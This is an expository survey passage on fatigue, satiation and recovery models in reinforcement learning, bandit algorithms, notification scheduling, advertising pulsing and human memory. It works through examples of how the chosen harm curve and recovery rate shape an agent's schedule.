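A controller can observe the fatigue level and incur a cost that depends on it. *SATA* (2025), a controller for legged robots, observes a fatigue value for each of 12 joints. It multiplies this value by the joint's torque, or turning force, to set a penalty, so the penalty for the same torque is larger when the joint is more fatigued.

*Designing Fatigue-Aware VR Interfaces via Biomechanical Models* (Voleti and Poullis, 2026) penalises one agent for the fatigue caused by another agent's movements. One agent controls a simulated arm that presses three buttons in virtual reality, and the other chooses where the buttons go. The layout agent's reward depends only on the arm's predicted fatigue. In a study with human users, its layout caused significantly less perceived fatigue than a centred layout or one from a standard optimisation method. The simulated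 arm didn't match any particular user, but the model only has to rank layouts correctly to choose between them.

Cheema and colleagues instead let fatigue limit the force available. Their animated character learns to copy a recorded movement, such as a cartwheel. Each joint's maximum torque is its full torque multiplied by 1 − M_F, and the character observes M_F. A character trained only at full strength fell when the limits tightened. After further training with the limits in place, the character stood or walked between cartwheels until its strength returned, although no recording showed this. Its kicks and jumps also became lower as it tired.

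They compared this with an earlier method that puts fatigue in the reward. Under that method, the character kicked low while it was fresh and higher as its strength ran out. It also jumped higher than in the recording, apparently because its muscles could "rest" while it fell. Reversing the sign of the reward led to faster movements that used even more energy. The agent could accept a fatigue penalty in return for more imitation reward, but it could not exceed a torque limit.

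A torque limit has a different weakness. It does not penalize fatigue itself, so the agent saves strength only if the task will need it later. This matters when the agent controls a real person's muscles, because it could exhaust them in the last minute of a session without penalty. To prevent this, the designer would need both the limit, which describes what the body can do, and a penalty for the discomfort.

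### Fatigue at five times its normal speed

Fatigue builds up over minutes, whereas a training run may last only seconds. Wannawas, Subramanian and Faisal (2021) faced this problem in *Neuromechanics-based Deep Reinforcement Learning of Neurostimulation Control in FES cycling*, when they trained an agent to stimulate six leg muscles electrically so that a paralysed person could pedal. The agent observed the pedals' angle and speed, the desired speed and the fatigue of each muscle. Its reward penalised speed error and effort, measured as the square of the stimulation, but not fatigue.

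Each training run lasted at most ten seconds, divided into steps of a tenth of a second. Wannawas and colleagues made fatigue and recovery five times faster during training so that these short runs covered a wide range of fatigue. With the rates in the example above, ten seconds of full effort fatigues 9 percent of the units at normal speed and 38 percent at the faster speed. Multiplying both rates by five doesn't change R/(F + R), the fraction of strength left under endless effort, which stays at 9 percent. If only F were five times larger, it would drop to 2 percent.

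The legs and pedals still move at normal speed, so the agent learns the wrong relation between movement and fatigue. In training, a ten-second pause removes about 5 percent of the fatigue, but in a real muscle with these rates it would remove 1 percent. An agent that had to plan breaks would make them too short. It could also be too reluctant to use strength, because more of the resulting fatigue would fall within the short future it considers. The cycling agent was less exposed to these errors because holding a speed mainly requires knowing how strong each muscle is now, which it could observe directly.

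In simulation, the agent kept closer to the desired speed than two conventional controllers did. When tired muscles had to speed up from 5 to 8 radians per second, its typical error was 0.39, compared with 2.17 and 1.47 for the others, which never reached the target. But only the agent received the fatigue levels, and nobody could yet measure them in a real leg. A cyclist used a stimulation pattern derived from the agent to win silver at the Cybathlon 2020, a competition for people who use assistive technology. The pattern was fixed and the cyclist controlled its intensity, so the race didn't test how the agent responds to fatigue.

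Later work replaced the missing measurement with an estimate. In *Towards AI-controlled FES-restoration of arm movements*, Wannawas and Faisal (2023) trained a neural network to infer the hidden condition of a simulated arm from its past movements and stimulation. A controller with this estimate kept reaching the target angles as the muscles tired, while one without it drifted further from them. The advantage was slight over a whole 60-second example.

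Their training runs started at random fatigue levels, as did those of Cheema and colleagues. Random starts cover the range of fatigue levels without changing the rates, but the animation work also uses fast rates. Cheema and colleagues trained with F = 1 and R = 0.01. If these are rates per second, fatigue sets in about 100 times as fast as in a human muscle.

### Tired Actor

*Tired Actor* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) applies the torque limit to a single agent that learns to copy 11,313 motion recordings with a simulated body. The agent observes 69 fatigue levels, one for each direction in which a joint can turn.

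Most movements need less than a tenth of the maximum torque, so moderate fatigue hardly affects them. Zhang and colleagues therefore start many training runs with the body nearly exhausted. They draw the remaining strength from an exponential distribution that shifts towards zero as training proceeds. By the end, about 26 percent of runs start with less than a tenth of full strength, compared with 10 percent if all levels were equally likely.

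The table shows how often the trained agent completed a recording without its joints straying more than half a metre from it on average.

| Fatigued at the start | Strength left | Success on training recordings | Success on 140 new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 96.9% | 94.3% |
| 95% | 5% | 91.1% | 89.3% |

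On the new recordings, the first 90 points of fatigue reduce success by 3.6 points, and the next 5 points of fatigue reduce it by another 5 points. Fatigue changes smoothly, but its effect on the task is close to a threshold, which lies where the remaining strength is no longer enough for the movement.

The rates F and R matter as much as the starting level. The table uses F = 2 and R = 0.05, for which sustained effort leaves 2.4 percent of full strength. When F was raised to 10, this fell to 0.5 percent and success on the new recordings fell to 76.5 percent. When R was also raised to 0.2, remaining strength rose to 2.0 percent and success to 93.2 percent.

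When it started without fatigue, the agent trained with a fatigue model succeeded on 97.9 percent of the 140 new recordings. The same agent trained without the model succeeded on 96.4 percent, a difference of two recordings. On 7,200 recordings from another collection, the figures were 71.4 and 70.2 percent. The difference in style was clearer. Over 500 walking recordings, the fatigue-aware agent's steps averaged 0.385 metres, compared with 0.407 metres for the other agent.

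This character rarely stops to recover, unlike the one that rested between cartwheels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires the character to match the recording at every frame, so it keeps going and falls. An agent that observes its exact fatigue level can still fail to rest if its reward leaves no time for it. The reward also includes a fatigue term, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a way to minimise fatigue, but the printed formula gives it a positive sign and, taken literally, would reward the agent for being tired.

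### Measured endurance and recovery

The model fits sustained effort well. In *A three-compartment muscle fatigue model accurately predicts joint-specific maximum endurance times*, Frey-Law, Looft and Heitsman (2012) chose the two rates for each joint and compared predicted endurance times at loads from 10 to 90 percent of maximum strength with curves summarising earlier experiments. The typical error ranged from 2.7 seconds for the shoulder to 11.2 seconds for the ankle.

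Work with breaks is harder to predict. In *Mathematical Models of Localized Muscle Fatigue*, Rashedi and Nussbaum (2015) fitted the original model separately to sustained and interrupted work by hand muscles. The typical error was 14 seconds for sustained work and 206 seconds for interrupted work, where people lasted between 1 and 12 minutes. The best-fitting value of R was also about eight times as high for interrupted work. This raises the load the muscle could hold forever from 7 to 29 percent of full strength, so a designer who fitted the model to one kind of work could set a badly wrong limit for the other. But the interrupted data came from only four studies of different hand muscles.

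The rest multiplier corrects much of this error. Using data from 63 publications, Looft and colleagues found that the multiplier reduced the error in predicted strength loss from 19–29 percentage points to 6–10. Looft and Frey-Law confirmed the improvement in new shoulder tests on 20 people (*Adapting a fatigue model for shoulder flexion fatigue*, 2020). But Rashedi and Nussbaum cite earlier work by Looft in which the multiplier improved predictions of strength and made predictions of endurance time much worse.

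The three-compartment model also matches measured recovery poorly over longer rests. *Modeling and Validation of Fatigue and Recovery of Muscles* reports that people's strength was 58.8 percent of its maximum after a simulated demolition task, 66.2 percent after one minute of rest and 82.1 percent after six. The paper's own recovery model predicts that reaching 95 percent would take about 16 minutes. With R = 0.001, the three-compartment model would recover too slowly without the multiplier, reaching only 71 percent after six minutes, and too quickly with r = 15, reaching 83 percent after one minute. The measured recovery also slowed down more than any single rate allows.

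A second fatigued group can represent slower recovery. In *A four-compartment controller model of muscle fatigue for static and dynamic tasks* (2025), Yang, Rakshit and colleagues had 32 volunteers alternate minute-long bouts of full-effort movement with strength tests. The three-compartment model predicted almost no further loss of strength after the first bout, because its simulated muscles recovered extensively during the tests, but real strength kept falling. Faster movement also caused more fatigue in most muscle groups, which the model can't reproduce. Adding a slowly recovering group raised the model's correlation with shoulder measurements of four other people from about 0.7 to between 0.83 and 0.98. The fitted recovery rate implies that half of this slow fatigue remains after 16 hours, but that figure is extrapolated from a simulated session of less than 12 minutes.

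Mental fatigue may follow the model even less closely. Muscle fatigue comes partly from the nervous system, which sends a weaker signal to the muscle, but *Applying a muscle fatigue model when optimizing load-sharing between muscles* leaves this part out because it can cause changes over several days. The rest multiplier represents returning blood flow, and there is no similar reason to expect an office worker's attention to recover 15 times as fast whenever the assistant is silent, especially if the worker is still busy with something difficult.

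Mental fatigue is also harder to measure than muscle fatigue. A researcher can check a muscle's remaining strength by asking someone to push as hard as they can, and can express any load as a share of that maximum. Patience and concentration have no agreed maximum. A designer who applied the muscle equations to mental fatigue would first have to find out what counts as load, what counts as rest, and whether a bad day still has an effect several days later.

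## Repeated recommendations, reminders and advertising: why agents alternate bursts and rest

There is no agreed limit to people's patience, but companies that send songs, reminders or advertisements can count how often people respond. Responses usually fall when the same item is repeated and rise again after a pause, so boredom behaves much like muscle fatigue. In models of this pattern, the best schedules often alternate exposure with rest. The rest sometimes benefits the person, but it can also lower only the model's cost, because of the harm curve or recovery rate the designer chose.

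### Songs that wear out and recover

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, start from the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a program repeatedly chooses one of several options and learns from the rewards. In the standard version, the average reward of each option stays fixed. In theirs, each option, such as a song, has a satiation level s that starts at zero. After each step the level becomes

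s′ = ρ(s + u),

where u is 1 if the program played the song and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the share of satiation that survives a step (the paper writes γ). Playing the song gives a reward of b − λs, where b is its appeal to a fresh listener and λ is the loss per unit of satiation. The full model adds random noise to the level.

Let b = 10, λ = 4 and ρ = 0.5. If the program plays one song over and over, the rewards are 10, 8, 7, 6.5, ..., approaching 6. If it alternates between this song and another with the same parameters, each song rests for one step between plays and its reward settles at about 8.67.

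Leqi and colleagues prove that, without noise, cycling through identical songs in a fixed order is optimal. The total loss from satiation is a sum over pairs of plays of the same song. A pair d steps apart adds λρᵈ to the loss, so the program should keep repeats far apart. It doesn't need to know any of the three numbers to do this, because a greedy program, which always picks the song with the highest immediate reward, produces this cycle.

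A greedy program can do worse than the best plan when the songs differ. Suppose a favourite song has b = 2.875 and a plainer one has b = 2, both with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and the program makes four plays. The greedy program plays the favourite three times for 2.875, 2.375 and 2.125. Either song then gives 2, for a total of 9.375. Playing the plainer song third loses 0.125, but the favourite recovers enough to give 2.5 on the fourth play, and the total rises to 9.75.

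Finding the best plan for a long run is slow because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. A program can instead plan w steps, play them and plan again. Over T steps without noise, its total reward falls short of the best by at most

⌈T/w⌉ · λρ(1 − ρ^(T−w)) / (1 − ρ)²,

where ⌈T/w⌉ is the number of plans and λ and ρ are the largest values for any song. In a test with five songs and 30 steps, computing the best plan took 1,610 seconds. Programs that looked up to 15 steps ahead took less than two seconds and earned a similar reward. The guarantee is much weaker than this performance: for w = 15 it allows a loss of about 116, in a task where no plan could earn more than 300.

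If the program doesn't know λ and ρ, it first plays each song many times in a row, fits the two numbers to the falling rewards, and then plans. This is a risky way to learn about recovery because permanent and fading boredom can look the same until there is a pause, as with the four interruptions in a row. If listeners had tired of the song for good, the program could plan rests that restore nothing. To reveal the mistake, the program needs gaps of different lengths, because with equal gaps the model can fit any decline that shrinks by a constant factor.

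Cao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models*, study boredom without recovery. An item's appeal within a session falls with the number of similar items the user has already seen, and users may leave at any time. The best order is easy to compute, because the program only has to rank the items in each category by relevance, reduce each score according to its rank, and sort all the items by the result. It never pauses, because waiting doesn't lower the count of similar items seen.

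### Schedules with fixed periods

A simpler model of recovery stores only the time since each option was last used. In *Recovering Bandits*, Pike-Burke and Grünewälder (2019) let each option's reward depend on this time through an unknown curve that the program learns. An option used five times in a row therefore has the same state as one used once. If the waiting times have a maximum, there are finitely many states, so any fixed rule, including the best one, eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats the same cycle from there.

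Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021), in *Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards*, apply this model to live-streamed sales, where a presenter might promote 50 products a day from a pool of 500. They assume only that a longer rest never lowers a product's reward. Greedy choice can then be arbitrarily bad. Suppose one product always earns 0.5, while another earns 1 if the presenter promoted it yesterday and 100 after a longer rest. A greedy presenter with one slot promotes the second product every day and earns 1 a day, while alternating the two earns about 50.

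Their schedules give each product its own fixed period, and these periods must be compatible. With one slot a day, a product due every second day will eventually clash with one due every third day, but periods of two and four days can coexist. Finding the best such schedule is NP-hard. The method uses powers of two to avoid clashes, which means rounding some periods away from their best values. In the long run, it earns at least a quarter of the best possible reward, whatever the recovery curves are. With K slots a day, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √K, so the schedules are close to optimal when there are many slots.

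### Duolingo's practice reminders

The language-learning app Duolingo uses a recovery rule to choose each learner's daily practice reminder from a pool of prewritten messages. It used to choose the message at random. Its engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, the data confirmed that a message is more persuasive when the learner hasn't seen it before. A standard bandit algorithm would find the best message and repeat it, so its novelty would wear off.

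Yancey and Settles (2020), in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, describe the replacement. Yan, in *Push Notifications*, explains that each message has a score, from which the algorithm subtracts a penalty that halves every fixed number of days. If the initial penalty is p, the half-life is τ days and the learner last received the message d days ago, the penalty is

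p × 2^(−d/τ).

If p is 8 points and τ is 10 days, a message with a score of 20 ranks for six days below another message that has 15 points and no penalty, and ranks above it from the seventh day. Duolingo based the spacing on the forgetting curve it also uses to measure word learning.

"Sleeping" refers to messages that are sometimes unavailable, such as one about a learner's streak of daily practice. Learners with long streaks often practise whatever message they get, which would make streak messages look more effective than they are. The algorithm corrects for this by comparing learners who received a message with learners who could have received it but got a different one.

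In a field test, the algorithm increased daily active users by 0.5 percent and the retention of new users by 2 percent over what Yancey and Settles call a strong baseline. Yan adds that completed lessons rose by 0.4 percent. These gains come from the whole algorithm, including its better choice of messages, so they don't measure the value of the spacing rule alone. They also don't show whether learners found the reminders less annoying. The algorithm chooses which reminder to send, and its reward is a completed lesson, so a learner who resents daily reminders but still practises counts as a success.

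### When modelled recovery favours bursts

Satiation in the song model lowers the program's own reward, which gives it a reason to spread out repeats. If the harm doesn't reduce the reward, the designer has to add a penalty for it, and the shape of that penalty affects the timing of the repeats.

Let the harm level fade in proportion to its size, so that hₜ₊₁ = ρhₜ + xₜ. Over a long run, the averages of hₜ₊₁ and hₜ are the same, so

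average h = average x / (1 − ρ).

Schedules with the same average exposure therefore have the same average harm level and differ only in how much the level varies around that average. For a saturating curve, *Jensen's inequality* implies that the average of F(h) is at most F of the average level, so bursts lower the average cost. For an accelerating curve, the average of F(h) is at least F of the average level, so an even schedule has the lowest average cost. For a straight curve, timing does not affect the average cost. These results apply to level pricing, which charges F(h) at every step. Under undiscounted increment pricing, the charges cancel over every complete cycle, whatever the curve.

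Suppose the office assistant sends one message per step on average and never more than two, ρ is 0.9, and the curve is F(h) = h/(h + 5). If it sends one message every step, the level stays at 10 and the cost is 10/15, or 0.67 per step. Now suppose it sends two messages per step for a very long time and then none for an equally long time. The level is near 20 for almost half the time, with a cost of about 0.8 per step, and near zero for almost half, so the average cost approaches 0.40 per step.

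The table gives average costs for bursts of different lengths, each followed by an equally long rest. The accelerating curve is h²/150, which equals the saturating curve at a level of 10. The threshold harms cost 1 at every step when the level is at or above the threshold.

| Steps in each burst and each rest | Saturating | Accelerating | Threshold at 8 | Threshold at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sending | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 |
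| 1 | 0.666 | 0.669 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.663 | 0.683 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.653 | 0.723 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.520 | 1.083 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.461 | 1.207 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Very long | 0.400 | 1.333 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Short bursts save almost nothing with the saturating curve, because most of the level built up during one burst remains when the next one starts. The savings are large only when the rests are much longer than the ten steps or so that the level takes to fade. With ten-minute steps, a 50-step burst lasts more than eight hours, so the worker would get a full working day of constant messages followed by a day of silence.

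The cap on messages limits the possible saving. No schedule with at most two messages per step can cost less than 0.40, because a straight line from the curve's value at level 0 to its value at level 20 lies below the curve and equals 0.40 at level 10. If the assistant could send ten messages per step for one tenth of the time, the lower limit would be 0.095. With a saturating curve and no cap, a large enough burst would bring the cost per message close to zero.

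For threshold harm, the best timing depends on whether the average level is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 12, sending messages evenly never crosses it, and bursts can only add harm. If the threshold is 8, sending evenly keeps the level above it all the time, so any schedule that sometimes drops below it is an improvement. The assistant can do better by keeping the level just under 8 for five sixths of the time and sending two messages per step for the remaining sixth. As these phases get longer, the average cost approaches 1/6, or about 0.17.

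These comparisons assume that the value of the messages doesn't depend on their timing. If the second message in a step is worth less than the first, bursts lose reward, and the agent must weigh this loss against the reduction in harm. The best schedule also depends on how recovery works. In the muscle model with the rest multiplier, fatigue fades faster during complete rest, so breaks lower average fatigue and can favour pulsing even when the harm curve is straight.

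### Pulsed advertising

Advertisers have studied the same choice for decades with the opposite aim of maximizing the average response. Sasieni (1971), in *Optimal Advertising Expenditure*, found that a firm should bring its sales to a certain level and hold them there. Feinberg (1992), in *Pulsing Policies for Aggregate Advertising Models*, explains that the firm should do this by spending evenly if each extra dollar has less effect than the one before. Likewise, if each extra unit of exposure adds less harm than the one before, even exposure is the most harmful schedule for a given average.

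The advice changes if the response is S-shaped, so that small budgets achieve little and returns rise before they fall. Mahajan and Muller assumed this in a 1986 model of new-product awareness. In Feinberg's account of such models, the firm should switch as fast as possible between no advertising and a high level, a policy known as *chattering*. This avoids the spending levels at which money is least effective. Sasieni had already noted that real firms can't switch that often and should use short intervals at each level instead. *Optimal Advertising Strategies* (Sasieni, 1989) later showed that the average response falls as the cycle gets longer.

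Neither result explains why firms advertise in distinct campaigns with long gaps. Feinberg therefore adds a smoothing step, in which consumers respond to a quantity z that moves gradually towards current spending, the same kind of fading as in the harm level. Smoothing turns very fast switching into constant exposure, which removes the advantage of chattering. Very long cycles are still inefficient, so the best cycle can have an intermediate length. In a numerical example without smoothing, profit was 0.210 with the best constant budget and 0.250 with chattering, or 19 percent more. With smoothing, pulsing beat constant spending only if z adjusted fast enough. At slower rates, constant spending appeared to be best, for the same reason that five-step bursts save so little in the table.

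The model in *Planning Media Schedules in the Presence of Dynamic Advertising Quality* (Naik, Mantrala and Sawyer, 1998) is closer to the songs and reminders. An advertisement loses effectiveness through repetition and age, and regains it while off the air as viewers forget the details. Pulsing can then produce more total awareness than continuous advertising, even if the response to spending has diminishing returns. *An Aggregate Advertising Pulsing Model with Wearout Effects* (1992) also finds that wear-out can make pulsing better, whether the response has diminishing returns or is S-shaped. *On the superiority of pulsing under a concave advertising market potential function* (Mesak and Ellis, 2009) gives a different reason for pulsing. In its model, advertising also enlarges the potential market. Each of the two effects can have diminishing returns while their product grows at an increasing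 rate, which can make pulsing superior.

Naik and colleagues fitted their model to awareness surveys for a cereal and a milk chocolate. The best schedules found by a search algorithm were pulsed for both brands, and the model predicted that many schedules would beat the one the company had used. But the model did not fit the surveys decisively better than an older one by Nerlove and Arrow, under which all of the schedules would produce the same total awareness. The surveys therefore gave limited support to the part of the model that favours pulsing. The field studies that Feinberg reviewed had often favoured even spending, but not conclusively.

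### Rest that exists only in the model

A pulsed schedule can be good for the worker. If the first message of an afternoon ruins their concentration and later ones do little more harm, sending all the messages on one afternoon leaves the other afternoons undisturbed. Firms can have a similar reason to bunch their advertising spending. *Advertising Cost Interactions and the Optimality of Pulsing* proves that fixed costs and the costs of pulsing can together make pulsing optimal.

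The same schedule is harmful if the designer has the wrong curve. Suppose the assistant uses the saturating curve in the table, but the worker's harm accelerates. Switching from even sending to 50-step bursts lowers the cost the assistant calculates by 22 percent but raises the real harm by 62 percent. During a burst, the assistant assumes another message will hardly add to the worker's annoyance, but that may be when another message does the most damage.

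Overestimating how fast people recover causes a different error. Suppose the designer uses the right saturating curve this time, but sets ρ to 0.5 when its true value is 0.9.

| | Designer's model, ρ = 0.5 | Real worker, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of even sending | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| Cost of ten steps on, ten steps off | 0.240 | 0.653 |
| Saving from pulsing | 16% | 2% |

Ten steps of rest remove about 65 percent of the annoyance, whereas the designer's model predicts that they remove almost all of it. The next burst adds to what remains. The agent would gain much less from pulsing than it expects, and the real cost would be 2.7 times the predicted cost. If the agent can also choose how many messages to send, it will probably send too many, because each appears to do little lasting harm.

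The prediction that a trained agent would exploit an error in a person's modelled recovery comes from this arithmetic, and there seems to be no published case of an agent learning to do so. The animated character that rested between cartwheels shows that agents can discover alternating effort and rest without any example of it, but its fatigue was part of the simulation, so its recovery was real within the task. Duolingo's spacing rule is closer to the office assistant in its effect on people, but engineers wrote it by hand.

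To test whether the schedule helps, the designer could send two groups of workers the same number of messages, evenly to one group and in bursts to the other, and compare the working time they lose. Like the noise studies, this would change only the spacing. The experiment is needed because a day of messages followed by a day of silence looks the same whether or not the schedule helps. Measurements should continue through the silent days, because recovery in the model happens then.

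### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to replace the saturating charge with a linear one. A charge of h/15 comes to 0.67 per step for every schedule that averages one message per step, so the agent gains nothing by bunching messages. An accelerating charge penalizes bursts, which also protects against large but rare peaks. Both charges are wrong for a person whose harm does saturate. With the accelerating charge, the agent would space messages evenly and cause actual harm of 0.67 per step, although long bursts with long rests could bring it close to 0.40. The worker would be interrupted regularly instead of having some undisturbed days.

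The designer could keep the saturating curve and add a charge for the highest level so far, which needs one more number in the state. Fifty-step bursts raise the level to almost 20, compared with 10 for even sending. But they save 0.147 per step, or 147 over 1,000 steps, so the charge would have to be about 15 per unit of peak level to outweigh the savings. In a task that never ends, the savings eventually exceed any fixed charge. Also, after one charge for a peak, the agent can return to that level without another. Resetting the recorded peak every week limits both problems, but after one day with a high peak, the agent can still return to that level for the rest of the week without a further charge.

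A charge on exposure itself doesn't depend on any assumption about recovery, so the agent can't reduce it by exploiting a mistake in the recovery rate. A fixed charge per message reduces the total number of messages but leaves the incentive to bunch them, because every schedule with the same total incurs the same charge. A cap on messages per step limits bunching directly. In the example with the saturating curve, lowering the cap from 2 messages to 1.2 reduces the largest possible saving from 40 percent to 12 percent, but it also prevents the assistant from sending a second urgent message when it matters.

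Companies already limit message volume in this way, based on people's behavior. Yan describes how Pinterest gave users random weekly limits and recorded who unsubscribed. Its model learned from each person's assigned limit instead of the number of messages sent. People who unsubscribe early receive few messages, so a model trained on the number sent would wrongly treat small volumes as a cause of unsubscribing. The resulting system sent 6 to 24 percent fewer notifications, and the click rate rose by 11 to 31 percent. Twitter waited two months before measuring the effect of a limit, since people may respond well to frequent notifications at first and lose interest later.

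*Is now a good time?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter also used reinforcement learning to decide when to send individual notifications. In a production experiment, more users stayed. Retention and unsubscribing are useful checks on a recovery model because they come from real people, but they reveal only annoyance strong enough to change what people do. Someone who depends on an app for news or work may put up with a great deal before leaving.

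Finally, the designer can assume slow recovery. If the assistant must keep the average harm level at or below 10, it can send one message per step when ρ is 0.9, but only one every two steps when ρ is 0.95. A designer who cautiously assumes 0.95 when the true value is 0.9 therefore gives the worker only half the messages the limit allows.

Assuming slow recovery may not be cautious when the charge saturates. At one message per step, raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the modelled level from 10 to 20, where the charge curve is flatter. The charge for a small increase in the sending rate falls from 0.22 to 0.16 per extra message, so the agent has less reason to hold back. A designer who wants slow recovery to restrain the agent has to combine it with a straight or accelerating charge, or with a limit on the level.

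A single recovery rate also can't describe people who recover quickly at first and slowly afterwards, as muscles do. With a rate that fits the first hour after a burst, the estimated harm would disappear too early over the following week. With a rate that fits the week, the agent would hold back some messages in the first hour that the person could have taken without trouble.

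## Human memory: exponential and power-law fading

Forgetting, like muscle recovery, is fast at first and slower later. Psychologists have measured it since the 1880s, so memory is a good case for studying how much of the exposure history is needed to calculate a fading level. In this section, an exposure is one viewing of an item, such as a foreign word, and the level is the strength of the memory. Remembering a word does no harm, but the same arithmetic would apply to a harmful memory, such as that of an insult.

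### When one number is enough

Suppose each viewing leaves a trace and the strength of the memory is the sum of its traces. If each trace keeps a share ρ of its size from one day to the next, one number is enough, with the same rule as for the office worker's fading annoyance:

h′ = ρh + x.

With exponential fading, every trace loses the same share each day, so it doesn't matter whether h comes from one recent viewing or several old ones. *Retroactive Interference Model of Power-Law Forgetting* similarly notes that when memories disappear at random, exponential fading means a memory's chance of being lost doesn't depend on its age.

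Only exponential fading makes the sum of traces a sufficient statistic. If viewings can differ in intensity, a strong old trace can be the same size today as a weak new one. The sum is sufficient only if the two stay equal on every later day, so traces of every age must lose the same share per day.

With a power law, a trace of age t has size t^(−d). If d is 0.5, a one-day-old trace loses 29 percent of its size over the next day, while a 100-day-old trace loses 0.5 percent.

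### Two histories with the same strength today

ACT-R, a computer model of the mind that psychologists use to simulate experiments, adds up traces of this kind. Dimov (2016), in *Connections between ACT-R's declarative memory system and Minerva2*, gives its equation for the activation of a memory as

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d)),

where the t's are the times since each use. According to Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, d is usually 0.5, so each trace is 1/√t. *Fractional Dynamics and Multi-Slide Model of Human Memory* (2014) notes that the traces fade independently of one another. The logarithm acts like a harm curve applied to their sum. It is a bent curve, so a fixed advance charge per exposure, which works for any fading pattern when the harm curve is straight, would be wrong here.

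Suppose learner A saw a word once, yesterday, and learner B saw it four times, all 16 days ago. Both sums equal 1 today, since 1/√1 = 1 and 4/√16 = 1. The table shows what happens if neither learner sees the word again.

| Days from now | A: one viewing, yesterday | B: four viewings, 16 days ago |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

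A program that stored only today's strength would predict the same future for both learners. Adding a second number, such as a count of viewings, would separate these two but not every pair. Any two different viewing histories lead to different future strengths. If we extend the formula for future strength back into the past, it goes to infinity at the moment of each viewing, so the formula contains the date of every viewing. An exact summary must therefore contain those dates too. The battery program could delete small cycles once a larger movement had closed them, but a program for power-law memory can never delete a viewing, because its trace always affects future strength.

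### Which curve people follow

Some of the evidence for power-law forgetting comes from fitting different curves to the same data. In *On the Form of Forgetting*, Wixted and Ebbesen (1991) tested people's recall of words and recognition of faces, and pigeons' ability to match a sample after a delay. In all three experiments, a power function described forgetting better than five alternatives, including an exponential.

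Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, suggest why memory might have this form. They found that the chance of an item coming up again in *New York Times* text, parents' speech to children and electronic mail depended on the frequency, recency and pattern of its earlier appearances in the same way that memory does. They argue that memory is adapted to these regularities, so that people tend to remember what they are likely to need.

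The evidence against a plain exponential is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *One Hundred Years of Forgetting*, fitted 105 two-parameter functions to 210 published data sets. The four best were the logarithm, the power function, and an exponential and a hyperbola in the square root of time, which fitted almost equally well. Forgetting may also follow a power function of time on one measure of memory but not on another.

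Anderson and Tweney (1997), in *Artifactual power curves in forgetting*, raise the more basic objection that averaging can produce a power curve even when no individual's forgetting follows one. Suppose three people forget exponentially, with half-lives of 1, 10 and 100 days. Their average retention is 81 percent after one day, 48 percent after ten and 17 percent after a hundred, a curve with a long tail like a power law's. The 48 percent average on day 10 combines individual retention of 0.1, 50 and 93 percent.

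If each person's memory fades exponentially, but at a different rate, the agent needs one level per person and has to learn each person's rate. If each person's memory has a long tail, the agent needs several levels per person. *A Power-Law Model of Psychological Memory Strength in Short- and Long-Term Recognition* supports the second explanation. It estimates memory strength from a model of how people recognise items, and finds that it closely follows a power function of the lag between study and test. The model also accounts for the response times of individual subjects, so this evidence doesn't rest on group averages alone.

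### A power law built from exponentials

Averaging is a problem for psychologists, but it gives designers a useful method. A power law is exactly a weighted mixture of exponentials with every possible fading rate r:

t^(−β) = (1/Γ(β)) ∫ r^(β−1) e^(−rt) dr,

where the integral runs over all positive r and Γ(β) is a constant, √π when β is 0.5. Replacing the integral with a sum over a few rates gives an approximation. Each rate needs one level, updated by its own version of h′ = ρh + x, and the memory's strength is a weighted sum of the levels.

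Beylkin and Monzón (2010), in *Approximation by exponential sums revisited*, prove how many terms are enough. Let ε be the largest relative error allowed and δ the shortest age divided by the longest. The number of terms they need is at most

(1/10) · (2 ln(1/ε) + ln β + 2) · (ln(1/δ) + (1/β) ln(1/ε) + ln ln(1/ε) + 3/2).

For β = 0.5, ages from 1 to 100 days and an error of 2 percent, the bound is 14 terms. Each further tenfold increase in the time span adds about two. Improving accuracy adds more, since reducing the error to 0.1 percent over the same 100 days raises the bound to 33. A longer span needs few extra terms because each rate is a fixed multiple of the one before it, and each term mainly covers ages close to its own half-life.

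The bound is cautious. For a related approximation by Gaussian curves, Beylkin and Monzón found that the number of terms grew almost in proportion to the number of correct digits, more slowly than their formula implies. A fit by hand of four terms to 1/√t gives

1.15 × 2^(−t/0.6) + 0.44 × 2^(−t/4) + 0.165 × 2^(−t/25) + 0.12 × 2^(−t/225),

with half-lives of 0.6, 4, 25 and 225 days. Between day 1 and day 100 its error never exceeds about 2 percent. All the traces are positive, so the error in a sum of traces can't exceed 2 percent either, however many viewings there are in that period.

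The next table applies this fit to the two learners. Each entry is a level multiplied by its weight.

| Half-life of the level | A today | B today | A in 9 days | B in 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 days | 0.362 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 days | 0.370 | 0.110 | 0.078 | 0.023 |
| 25 days | 0.160 | 0.424 | 0.125 | 0.330 |
| 225 days | 0.120 | 0.457 | 0.116 | 0.444 |
| Sum, before rounding | 1.012 | 0.990 | 0.319 | 0.798 |
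| Exact power law | 1 | 1 | 0.316 | 0.800 |

Most of A's strength is in the two fast levels and most of B's is in the two slow ones, so the program can predict that A will forget sooner. It doesn't need to store any dates, but a table of states grows far larger with four levels than with one.

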